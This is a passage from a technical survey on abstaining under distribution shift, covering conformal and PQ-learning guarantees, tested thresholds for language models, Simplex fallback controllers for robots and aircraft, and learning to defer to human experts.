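They also prove that PQ learning and this subroutine's task are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Under standard assumptions, PQ learning is therefore harder than ordinary learning without noise but easier than learning from arbitrarily wrong labels.

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) found faster algorithms by assuming that the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, while the new inputs can still be anything. Their algorithm searches for a polynomial whose square is much larger on average over the new inputs than it would be under the training distribution. It then refuses the inputs where the square is extreme, since nearly all of them must be outliers, and repeats the search.

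For a classifier with a flat boundary and noiseless labels, the running time is about k^(log 1/ε), where k is the number of features. Earlier algorithms took time exponential in a power of k. With noisy labels, the exponent grows to roughly 1/ε⁴, or 10,000 for ε = 10%, so the advance is theoretical and an operator could not use it.

The same paper also studies a more drastic kind of refusal, in which the learner tests the new inputs as a group and may reject the whole set if it detects a shift. If there is no shift, it has to accept the set and answer accurately. Earlier tests could reject a set because of a tiny, harmless shift. Goel and colleagues give the first tests that tolerate moderate shifts, with D up to a constant times ε.

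### Reweighting old examples

Conformal prediction, a widely used family of statistical methods, doesn't need PQ learning's assumption that the true rule is simple. It uses labeled examples to set a cutoff, then returns all the answers to a new input that score above it. If the cutoff is right, the returned set contains the correct answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The basic method requires the labeled examples and the new inputs to come from the same distribution.

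Weighted conformal methods correct for covariate shift by weighting each labeled example in proportion to its density ratio. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, trace them to work by Ryan Tibshirani and others in 2019. Suppose half the labeled examples are easy and half are hard, and a model is wrong on 2% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 11%. If 90% of the new inputs are hard, the density ratios are 0.2 for easy inputs and 1.8 for hard ones, and the reweighted error rate is

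0.5·0.2·2% + 0.5·1.8·20% = 18.2%.

The correction is accurate only if the ratios are. An operator who thought that 60% of new inputs were hard would use 0.8 and 1.2, and would expect an error rate of 12.8%. This example has only two ratios to estimate, but images or text may need a different one for every input. As in the grid audit, a new controller or a new group of users can change the ratios without warning. No weight can correct for kinds of input that never occur among the labeled examples.

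The guarantee also usually limits the failure rate across all inputs, rather than among only those the system answers. If a system answers only when the set contains a single option, which happens for 20% of inputs, a 10% failure rate across all inputs could mean that half of its answers are wrong.

### An error limit with a coverage floor

A system can meet almost any error limit by answering very little, so an operator who needs it to do some work will also set a minimum share of inputs it must answer. Liu and colleagues study when both limits can be guaranteed together. Their procedure looks for a confidence threshold at which, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of the answers given are wrong and the system answers at least a share β of new inputs. If it can't establish both for any threshold, it issues no guarantee for the system as a whole, which is separate from the system refusing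 to answer a particular input.

Some combinations of error limit and coverage floor are impossible however much data there is. The earlier model has a 1% chance of error on 700 of 1,000 inputs, 10% on another 200 and 40% on the last 100. If the error limit is 5% and the system answers the easiest 900, it makes 27 errors on average, 18 fewer than the 45 allowed. Each of the hardest inputs adds 0.4 errors on average and raises the allowance by 0.05, so the system can answer about 18/0.35 = 51 of them. The highest possible coverage is therefore 95.1%, so the system cannot meet a floor of 96%.

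Below that maximum, the cost depends on how close the floor comes to it. Let s be the distance between the highest possible coverage and the floor. Let κ be the amount by which the chance of error on the last inputs accepted exceeds the error limit, here 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the procedure needs about

β/(κs)² labeled examples from the old distribution and β/s² unlabeled ones from the new.

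| Coverage floor | Labeled examples | Unlabeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,800 | 340 |
| 94% | 59,000 | 7,200 |
| 96% | Impossible | Impossible |

The omitted constants may be large, so the table shows only how fast the requirements grow. An operator needs labels to check the error rate but can check coverage by counting answers. An operator who can't get a guarantee may therefore have too little of one kind of data, labeled or unlabeled, and plenty of the other.

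These amounts are enough if the density ratio is known for every input and never exceeds a fixed cap. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a range of error limits and floors, no valid procedure given only the cap can always succeed with substantially less data.

### When only a cap on the ratio is known

Knowing only the cap may not be enough, however much data is available. The proof sets the error limit and the coverage floor at 50% each and the cap at 2 or more. In its example, many of the inputs fall into a huge number of tiny groups, arranged in pairs. In each pair, the model is wrong on 75% of one group and 25% of the other. After the shift, one group in each pair becomes 1.5 times as common and the other becomes half as common.

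If the error-prone groups become more common, the model's error rate over the pairs is (1.5·75% + 0.5·25%)/2 = 62.5%, which is over the limit. If the safer groups become more common, it is (0.5·75% + 1.5·25%)/2 = 37.5%, well within the limit. The labeled examples show which groups are error-prone, and the unlabeled ones show which groups have grown. But to tell the two cases apart, the operator needs a labeled old example and a new input from the same pair. With enough pairs, this almost never happens, so the data look the same in both cases.

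A valid procedure must therefore withhold its guarantee in both cases, even though coverage in the good case could reach 75%, far above the floor. Collecting more data doesn't help, because for any sample size there is a world with still smaller groups. PQ learning avoids this problem by assuming a simple rule, which rules out such an intricate pattern of errors, and by setting no coverage floor on the new distribution.

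Liu and colleagues get around the impossibility by assuming that the ratio follows a simple pattern. Their practical procedure has five steps, which use separate portions of the data for estimating and testing:

1. Before looking at the data, divide all inputs into K groups and assume that the density ratio is the same throughout each group.
2. Estimate each group's ratio by dividing its share of the new inputs by its share of the old ones.
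3. For each candidate threshold, reweight the labeled examples and test whether the error rate is below α, with a margin for mistakes in the estimated ratios.
4. Test whether the threshold lets through at least a share β of the new inputs.
5. Choose the threshold with the highest guaranteed coverage among those that pass both tests. If none passes, issue no guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the assumption in the first step. In an adversarial simulation, Liu and colleagues let the ratio vary within groups in a way that favored inputs the model got wrong. The procedure then issued false guarantees, and nothing in its output revealed the problem.

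### The price of estimated ratios

Liu and colleagues ran the methods on 1,024 simulated settings, repeating each at least 1,000 times. They counted how often a method issued a false guarantee, either because too many answers were wrong or because coverage was below the floor.

| Method | Settings with a guarantee | Settings with significantly too many false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Known ratios | 583 | 0 |
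| Estimated ratios | 8 | 0 |
| Error limit without a floor | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |

The first two methods issued no false guarantees. The other three aren't presented as guaranteeing both promises under shift, so their failures mainly show what happens if an operator relies on them for that. The fall from 583 settings to 8 is more troubling because it shows that a procedure can be valid and still almost never allow an operator to use the system.

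More data helps, but a great deal may be necessary. In one setting, the version with known ratios always issued a guarantee once it had 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated ratios needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two versions differ in other details, so this gap somewhat overstates how much more data estimation alone requires. Guarantees also become rarer as the number of groups grows. With about a million examples, the procedure issued a guarantee every time for 4 groups, 72% of the time for 8, and never for 16. An operator thus has to choose between a coarse division that may be wrong and a fine one that needs too much data to be practical.

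Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on real questions, calibrating it on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and applying it to NewsQA, which asks about news articles. With an error limit of 10% and a coverage floor of 60%, the procedure issued no guarantee in any of the 2,000 runs, 1,000 with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

A method this cautious might have refused even if the target had been achievable, so the researchers used the correct answers to estimate the highest coverage possible within the error limit. It was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek, so the refusals were correct and more data would not have helped. Even with an error limit of 20%, DeepSeek reached only about 53% coverage. The operator would have needed a better model or a lower coverage floor.

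Taking the estimates at face value would have badly misled the operator with Llama. That method reported success in 99.9% of runs, but on average 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. With DeepSeek, it reported success only once, and that report was also wrong.

### Ranking answers by likelihood

Because formal guarantees are hard to obtain under shift, much of the practical work is on improving the score that decides which inputs to answer. *Know When to Abstain* (ICLR 2026) starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the best test for telling two distributions apart compares how likely an observation is under each. A selective classifier can apply this test by treating the inputs a model gets right as one distribution and those it gets wrong as the other.

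Suppose one kind of input accounts for 30% of the inputs a model answers correctly and 10% of those it answers incorrectly, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the model is right on 80% of all inputs, its odds of being right are 4:1 overall and three times that, 12:1, on this kind. The likelihood ratio is different from the density ratio, which compares how common an input is in use with how common it was in training. An exact likelihood ratio ranks inputs in the same order as an exact probability of being right, so any practical gain has to come from estimating that order more accurately than ordinary confidence scores do.

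The paper finds that several existing scores approximate this test, and it proposes new scores that consistently outperformed them in experiments on image and language tasks, which focused on covariate shift. A better ranking allows more answers at the same error rate, but the operator still has to choose the threshold, and a threshold set on old inputs may allow too many errors on new ones.

### Tested thresholds for language models

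*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its method is for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should receive a customer's message. A small statistical model estimates the risk of each choice from signals such as the language model's confidence, the gap between its top two options and the number of options.

As in the grid audit, the method tests progressively looser thresholds on labeled examples and keeps the last one before the first failure. A threshold passes only if there is 90% confidence that its error rate is below the target. The method also measures how far each input is from known kinds of data and applies a stricter threshold, if one is available, to unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee covers only kinds of data for which the developer has labeled examples. Saeed and colleagues state that no such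 guarantee is possible for shifts that nobody anticipated, and they report how often the method failed on such shifts.

They tested two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on nine shifted sets of questions. Three training runs of each model gave 27 tests. The target error rate was 10%, and a test counted as a violation if more than 10% of the answers given were wrong.

| Method | Coverage, 0.6B | Violations, 0.6B | Coverage, 4B | Violations, 4B |
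|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, tested threshold | 43.4% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal sets with one option | 53.6% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned score, one threshold | 37.9% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 3 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for all | 32.8% | 3 of 27 | 52.7% | 2 of 27 |

The learned score made the biggest difference, especially for the smaller model. Treating unfamiliar inputs separately had little effect, and the full method did no better overall than the simpler learned score with a single threshold. Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave the fewest violations, but the researchers found that rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The 27 tests share questions across training runs, so small differences in the counts may mean little.

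With a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV had no violations, but only because it answered almost nothing. Its coverage was 0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger one. Most runs had too few labeled examples to show that any threshold met the target.

No threshold can help much when a model is confidently wrong. The smaller model sorted bank customers' messages into 77 topics and financial news into 20, and on both tasks 30% to 60% of its most confident 5% of choices were wrong. Another test removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. SHIFT-JEV refused about 40% of these questions with either model and answered the rest.

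## Falling back to a simpler controller: the Simplex architecture

Refusing an uncertified output need not leave the task undone if a simpler, verified method can take over. Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Suppose a developer has a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. The developer also has a verified program for bubble sort, a slow method that keeps swapping neighboring items until they are all in order. The system combines them as follows:

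1. The fast program rearranges the list through a small verified component, which lets it move items but not add, delete or change them.
2. The system checks that no item in the result is smaller than the one before it.
3. If the result fails this check or isn't ready by a deadline, bubble sort does the job instead.

The final list is always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, and Sha notes that even a person could do it. The restriction in the first step is essential, because a program that could change items might turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1, which would pass the check.

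When the fast program fails, sorting only takes longer. For a million items, bubble sort may need about 500 billion comparisons, while an efficient method needs about 20 million. If unfamiliar lists make the fast program fail more often, the system becomes slower but never gives a wrong answer.

### Safe commands instead of correct ones

A command to a machine is usually harder to check than a sorted list. Whether an aircraft should turn left by 3 degrees depends on what happens afterwards, and often nobody can prove that the turn is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether a simpler controller could still keep the machine stable after the command, which is easier. The system rejects any command that might leave the simpler controller unable to do this and allows the rest, though some of those may be poor.

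In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module checks each of its commands and, when one fails, gives control to a verified baseline controller. The module checks only for safety, so a delivery robot's advanced controller could pass every check without delivering a parcel. The baseline controller doesn't have to deliver parcels either. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to maintain or recover safety.

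Sha's main real-world case is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller, written specifically for the aircraft, optimizes flight over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. These older laws are less capable, but engineers understand them much better. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

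Simplex was originally a way to upgrade software safely. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe factories that kept outdated programs because a faulty update could halt production. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This doesn't work for upgrades. If a minority of the computers get the new version, it has no effect, and if a majority do, a bug in it brings down the system. Copies also share design errors, a problem that *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as common in machine-learning components. With Simplex, a factory can run the new program while keeping a trusted one ready to take over.

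### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe. A state includes everything relevant to the machine's motion, such as its position and speed. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe a small rover whose baseline controller first brakes as hard as it can. The rover's safe default is to stand still at least 0.2 meters from any obstacle.

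A rover with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. In the simulations, the top speed was 0.8 meters per second and the maximum deceleration was 1.6 meters per second squared, so the longest braking distance was 0.8²/3.2 = 0.2 meters. The researchers added 0.01 meters in case part of an obstacle lay between two sensors. At full speed, the rover is therefore in the recoverable region if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 meters away.

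The decision module has to act well before the rover breaks the 0.2-meter limit. A rover at full speed needs 0.2 meters to stop, so if the module waited until a wall was that close, the rover would end up touching it. The module must also allow for the time between decisions. Suppose the rover is 0.45 meters from the wall and the advanced controller commands it to continue at full speed. The current state is recoverable, but the rover would travel 0.08 meters before the next decision, a tenth of a second later. That would leave it 0.37 meters from the wall, too close to stop without breaking the limit. The decision module simulates the command one step ahead and detects this, so it brakes now, and the rover stops 0.25 meters from the wall.

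### What a loose proof costs

The decision module can use only the part of the recoverable region that somebody has proved recoverable. Suppose the proof for the rover always assumed top speed. It would be valid, but it would require 0.41 meters of clearance even at 0.2 meters per second, when about 0.22 meters is enough. The decision module would then override the advanced controller unnecessarily whenever it tried to move slowly through a narrow gap. This is like a proof gate blocking correct answers, and it hands the rover to a controller that does the job worse.

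Most real proofs are somewhat loose. Verification tools for physical systems, like the range-based tools for neural networks, overestimate the set of states the machine could reach, and the overestimate grows with each step.

In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a small region of states from which the baseline controller is proved safe, and enlarge it while the system runs. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the system outside the region, the system tries to prove that the baseline controller would also be safe from the new state. If it succeeds, it adds the new states to the region and doesn't need to prove them safe again.

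In the introductory example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8. In each cycle, x either rises by 2 or falls by 1. The baseline controller makes x fall when x is between 0 and 5, but leaves its direction unchanged when x is 5 or above. The initial proof covers only the range from −1 to 2.

Suppose the advanced controller commands a rise in x from 2 to 4. The system proves that the baseline controller would bring x back down from 4, so it extends the region to 4 and allows the command. The advanced controller then commands a rise to 6, but the proof fails because the baseline controller would let x keep rising past 8. The system searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. It finds that two cycles of falling take x from 6 to 4, so it adds this sequence to the baseline controller as a rule and extends the region to 6. A second repair extends it to 8.

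The researchers also tested the method on a simulated racing car, whose baseline controller steers to the middle of the track and stops. The system started with no proved region. Over 15,000 control cycles, it extended the region 2,945 times and used the baseline controller 123 times. If each use lasted one cycle, the advanced controller was in charge more than 99% of the time. When the system tried to prove larger areas at once, it needed 803 extensions but used the baseline controller 268 times, because the larger claims were harder to prove.

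Each proof took less than a second on a desktop computer, compared with about 10 milliseconds for a check against the existing region. A second is a long time for a racing car, so if the computer is too slow, the baseline controller can take over while the proof runs. The result is then available for the next lap. Repairs take much longer. Ten laps with repairs took 4 hours to simulate on one track and 18 hours on another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before the system goes into use.

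### Black-Box Simplex

All of these designs need a proof about the baseline controller, which rules out many controllers that work well but are hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking individual plans instead. The decision module always keeps a stored sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe. In each cycle, the system does the following:

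1. The advanced controller proposes a single command.
2. The baseline controller extends that command into a sequence meant to bring the machine to safety.
3. The decision module uses a model of the machine to check the sequence. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the stored one stays.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the decision module deletes that command. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it indefinitely.

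Suppose a robot's stored sequence is "forward, brake, stay still". The robot moves forward, which leaves "brake, stay still". The advanced controller then proposes moving forward again, and the baseline controller returns another "forward, brake, stay still". If the simulation shows that the robot would hit a wall by following this new sequence, the decision module rejects it, and the robot brakes as previously planned.

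A sequence is permanently safe if the machine never enters a forbidden state while following it and then repeating its last command forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. The safety theorem states that if the first stored sequence is permanently safe, and the decision module accepts only permanently safe sequences, the machine never enters a forbidden state. The proof is by induction:

- At the start, the stored sequence is permanently safe by assumption.
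- Suppose the stored sequence is permanently safe at the beginning of some cycle. If the decision module accepts a new one, that sequence is permanently safe too, and if it rejects the new one, the old one remains. Either way, the next command leads to a permitted state, and what is left of the sequence is permanently safe from there. The same is therefore true at the beginning of the next cycle.

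The theorem assumes nothing about either controller, so both could be wrong, malicious or unprepared for the situation. In the terms used for proof gates, the sequence is a certificate, the two controllers together are the prover, and the decision module is the checker. The safety theorem corresponds to soundness, which also holds for every possible prover. But the theorem does depend on the model of the machine, including the limits on disturbances.

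Mehmood and colleagues stress that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because the decision module can simply reject every new sequence. A robot that starts at rest would then stay there forever, just as a classifier can avoid all errors by refusing every input. They therefore prove a second result, the transparency theorem. It states that the machine carries out every command from the advanced controller if three conditions hold:

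- Every command the advanced controller proposes is recoverable, meaning that some permanently safe sequence exists from the state it leads to.
- Whenever a permanently safe sequence begins with the proposed command, the baseline controller finds one.
- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

The proof is short. If the advanced controller's command is recoverable, there is a suitable sequence that starts with it. The baseline controller finds such a sequence, the decision module accepts it, and the machine carries out the advanced controller's command.

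These conditions are much harder to meet than those of the safety theorem. The second condition is like requiring a prover to find a certificate whenever one exists. In unfamiliar situations, a baseline controller may fail to find many safe sequences, and the decision module will then block safe commands.

### Robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots and aircraft. In the largest robot test, 12 robots started evenly spaced around a circle and had to reach the opposite side. The researchers weakened both controllers by limiting how long they could search for good commands. The decision module rejected the proposed sequence 10 times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

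In the aircraft tests, the advanced controller flew simulated F-16s straight across a circle, so they would have collided in the middle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system mentioned earlier. ACAS Xu gives advice about one other aircraft at a time, so the researchers adapted it to larger groups by following its advice about the closest one. They tested the networks alone and inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

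| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let them come well within 500 feet of each other, the usual definition of a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let the four aircraft pass much closer together, which was an improvement because they stayed nearer to the advanced controller's straight paths. These are single scenarios, so they illustrate the two theorems but don't show how often the design would interfere in ordinary traffic.

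The checks also need a fast computer. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. In the 2 seconds between decisions, it could simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds for 15 aircraft simulated one after another. The aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the middle of the largest circle, so a real system would need faster code or several processors. If a check ran out of time, the decision module would follow the stored sequence, which would keep the aircraft safe but give them less freedom.

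### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off after a failure until a person turned it back on. A machine that stays on the baseline controller may never finish its task, but switching back too early may make it alternate rapidly between the two.

Phan and colleagues avoid this by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the advanced controller than for leaving it in control. The rover needs 0.41 meters of clearance to continue at full speed, but the advanced controller regains control only when the clearance reaches 0.81 meters. The extra 0.4 meters is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps. The choice of margin doesn't affect safety, because the decision module still checks every command after the switch.

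The advanced controller can also train while the baseline controller is running. It continues to propose commands, which the rover doesn't carry out. The system simulates each command and gives it a large penalty if it would take the rover out of the recoverable region. The baseline controller was needed in 456 of 10,000 runs, for a total of 70,974 steps. The researchers updated the neural network at each of those steps, then tested it without Simplex on 1,000 starting positions.

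| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates improved the controller more than 3 million further steps of the original training did, probably because they concentrated on situations where it had been failing. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar surroundings.

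The penalties were crucial. In a separate experiment with a balancing pole, the researchers replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network only on the safe commands. The network then proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When they trained it on its own unrecoverable commands with a penalty, it proposed none. A developer who lets Simplex correct a controller's mistakes during training therefore also has to penalize those mistakes.

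### Protecting the baseline controller

The guarantee fails if a fault in the advanced controller also disables the baseline controller. Neural networks usually run on large operating systems with many possible bugs and unpredictable delays. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) therefore divide one computer into two isolated parts. One runs the neural network, and the other contains the baseline controller, the decision module and the connections to the sensors and motors. The network can only send suggestions, and the baseline controller takes over if they arrive too late.

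A test of the Simplex architecture used a real pole balanced on a rotating arm, which needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. The network's commands took between 0.3 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, so the slowest only just met the deadline. The system decides when to switch controllers using an instability index, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The baseline controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls to 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the baseline controller restored its balance.

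This version doesn't simulate commands one step ahead, so in principle a single bad command could move the pole from inside the region to a state it can't recover from. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but left out the simulation because computing time was limited, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests. That is reasonable for a laboratory pole, but it replaces part of the safety proof with experience.

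### Several baseline controllers

Different baseline controllers can recover from different states, so a system with several of them can leave the advanced controller more freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 meter of its path. One baseline controller drives at 1 meter per second and can recover from more states. The other drives at 1.5 meters per second and usually recovers faster. The decision module allows a command if at least one of the two baseline controllers could recover afterwards. Once the slower controller has brought the robot close enough to the path, the faster one can take over.

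The design also uses the shape of the path. A robot left of its path may be able to recover if the path bends left but not if it bends right. A single region for all paths must exclude every state that is dangerous on any of them. Jäger and colleagues instead compute a separate region for each range of curvature in advance, which takes about 100 minutes per controller. At run time, the decision module combines only the regions for the curves just ahead. This took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50 milliseconds between commands.

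In simulations, the researchers made the advanced controller steer the wrong way for 3 seconds. When the decision module switched to a baseline controller, the robot was on average 0.41 meters from its path if only the slower baseline was available, 0.39 meters if only the faster one was, and 0.44 meters if both were. Having both therefore gave the advanced controller slightly more freedom.

They also tested the system on a real urban route with a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. A baseline controller took over about once per run, excluding the start and end of the route, where sudden changes in the planned path triggered extra switches. The longest takeover lasted 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 meters from its path.

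### When the machine itself changes

Unfamiliar inputs may make an advanced controller choose badly, but they don't affect the baseline controller's proof. A change in the machine or its physical surroundings can invalidate that proof, as with the robot on a wet floor. The decision module would still switch at the old distance, so the baseline controller would brake too late even though it worked as designed.

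The delivery robot shows how little mismatch is needed. Its proof used a simplified motion model that left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. When the simulation used the same model, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and over 4,000 runs with the steering fault, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 meters. Jäger and colleagues then repeated the test on circular paths in a more realistic simulation and with the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation in any of these tests.

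| How far ahead the system looked | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 meters | 11.44 meters |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 meters | 2.31 meters |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 meters | 1.11 meters |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 meters | 0.68 meters |

Looking further ahead makes the system switch earlier, which leaves room for errors in the model. Looking half a second ahead was enough in the realistic simulation, but the real robot still had three violations. The researchers used these tests to choose 0.6 seconds for the urban route. The robot stayed safe there, but the original proof doesn't guarantee this because it applies to a machine without wheel slip.

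Monitors that compare sensor readings with the model, such as ModelPlex, can detect a mismatch of this kind, but the system then needs a fallback that works on the changed machine. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) proposes one. Its baseline controller estimates how much the machine's motion differs from the model and adjusts its commands to cancel much of the difference. The paper proves that under this controller, even a damaged machine stays within a distance ε of the path that an ideal, undamaged machine would take. The decision module then uses the ideal machine's recoverable region, shrunk by ε on every side. Designing for more serious damage increases ε, which leaves the advanced controller less freedom. If ε is too large, no region is left.

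The system switches to the baseline controller if the estimated difference is larger than an undamaged machine could produce, or if the machine is about to leave the region. In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft that suffered a physical failure, the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. It missed one type of failure, whose effects fluctuated very rapidly, because it filters out fast changes. In that case, the aircraft would keep using the advanced controller until it was about to leave the region. It would still be safe but would take longer to settle.

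The guarantee requires a known limit on how much a failure can change the machine's motion, and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes the sensors and actuators keep working, so it might cover a broken axle but not a jammed rudder. Wang and colleagues add that serious damage may change what counts as safe, for example by lowering the speed an aircraft's wings can withstand, and their design doesn't adjust for this.

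### Machines with no safe stop

A permanently safe sequence is easiest to find for a machine that can stop. Mehmood and colleagues note that a car can pull over to the side of the road and a drone can land at the nearest emergency site. Other machines have to keep working to stay safe. The pole on the rotating arm falls if the commands stop, so its baseline controller has to balance it for as long as the neural network is off, which requires working sensors, motors and electrical power.

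Some actions can't be undone. An artificial pancreas gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes and should keep their blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per liter. If it gives too much, it can't take the insulin back, and its baseline controller can only turn off the pump. The decision module therefore has to simulate each dose in advance and reject it if the patient's glucose would later fall below 4 even with the pump off.

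Phan and colleagues tested this in simulation with a deliberately undertrained neural network. On its own, the network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, and after retraining under Simplex it proposed none. But their definition of a recoverable state covers only low blood glucose. A person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long, so leaving the pump off to prevent low blood glucose can eventually cause dangerously high blood glucose. The simulation also relies on a model of the patient, and a model that fits one person may be wrong for another, or for the same person during an illness.

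Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair. In the F-16 tests, the first stored sequence made every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever, far enough apart to avoid collisions. This is permanently safe in the mathematical model, but real aircraft run out of fuel. Mehmood and colleagues describe circling as a way to allow time for human intervention, so the fallback depends on effective help arriving before the fuel runs out.

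## Deferring to a person

An aircraft that circles until someone intervenes relies on a person to solve its problem. Other systems routinely send difficult cases to a doctor, a loan officer or a remote operator. Deferring helps only if that person handles these cases better than the system, is free to take them, and can act in time. In unfamiliar conditions, any of these may not hold.

### When to hand over a case

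Learning to defer is a set of methods for training a system to decide which cases to answer and which to pass to an expert. The system should pass a case to the expert when the expert's expected error plus a penalty for asking is lower than the system's own expected error.

For a given input x, let E be 1 if the system's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let F be the same for the expert's answer. Let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers, and let β be the cost of asking, measured in errors. Training tries to minimize the average of

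(1 − r)·E + r·(F + β).

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give this objective without β, while Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, include a cost for each consultation. Since the system can choose separately for each input, it does best by deferring whenever

P(expert wrong | x) + β < P(system wrong | x).

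Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a scan, and we count asking a doctor as 0.1 errors. If the doctor is wrong on 15% of such scans, deferring has an expected loss of 0.25 errors, so the model should defer. If the doctor is wrong on 25%, the expected loss is 0.35 errors, so the model should answer. This is Chow's rule, except that the loss from refusing depends on how well the expert would handle each case.

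For a system behind a proof gate, deferring unproved answers to an expert reduces errors only if the expert is wrong less often than those answers are. The divisor model that proved 96% of its answers was wrong on about 35% of the rest, so even a fairly unreliable expert could help. The model that proved only 60% was wrong on about 3% of the rest, so an expert who was wrong 5% of the time would make things worse.

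The standard training method, which Mou and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag, treats deferral as one more answer. For each training case, it raises the model's score for the right answer, and also the score for deferral if the expert got that case right. The model then picks whichever option scores highest. If the expert is right with probability q, the ideal score for each answer is its probability divided by 1 + q, and the ideal score for deferral is q/(1 + q). With two possible answers at 70% and 30%, and an expert who is right 85% of the time, the scores are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46, so the model defers.

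### Learning what the expert is good at

Applying the rule requires knowing the expert's accuracy on each kind of case, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of all scans but only 60% of those that are hard for the model, while the model is right on 70% of the hard ones. Passing 100 hard scans to the doctor would then add 10 errors on average, even though the doctor's overall 90% is well above the model's 70%.

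Collecting this information takes a lot of labeling by experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) compares several standard methods that need every expert to label the whole training set. Each expert had to provide 50,000 labels for a set of everyday photographs and 8,000 for a set of skin lesion images. If a new expert joins, the developer has to collect labels again and retrain the system.

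Their alternative uses conformal prediction to list the plausible answers to each input. If the list contains one answer, the system gives it. If it contains several, the system usually picks the expert who has been best at distinguishing between those particular answers in the past. An expert who is right only 80% of the time overall may be the best person to tell a cat from a dog.

This method used 1,500 labels per expert for the photographs and 840 for the skin lesions. Its accuracy was competitive with that of the standard methods on the photographs. On the lesions, it was more accurate than all of them with two of the three models tested. The skin experts were simulated, however, so the results show how much data the method needs but not how well it would work with real dermatologists.

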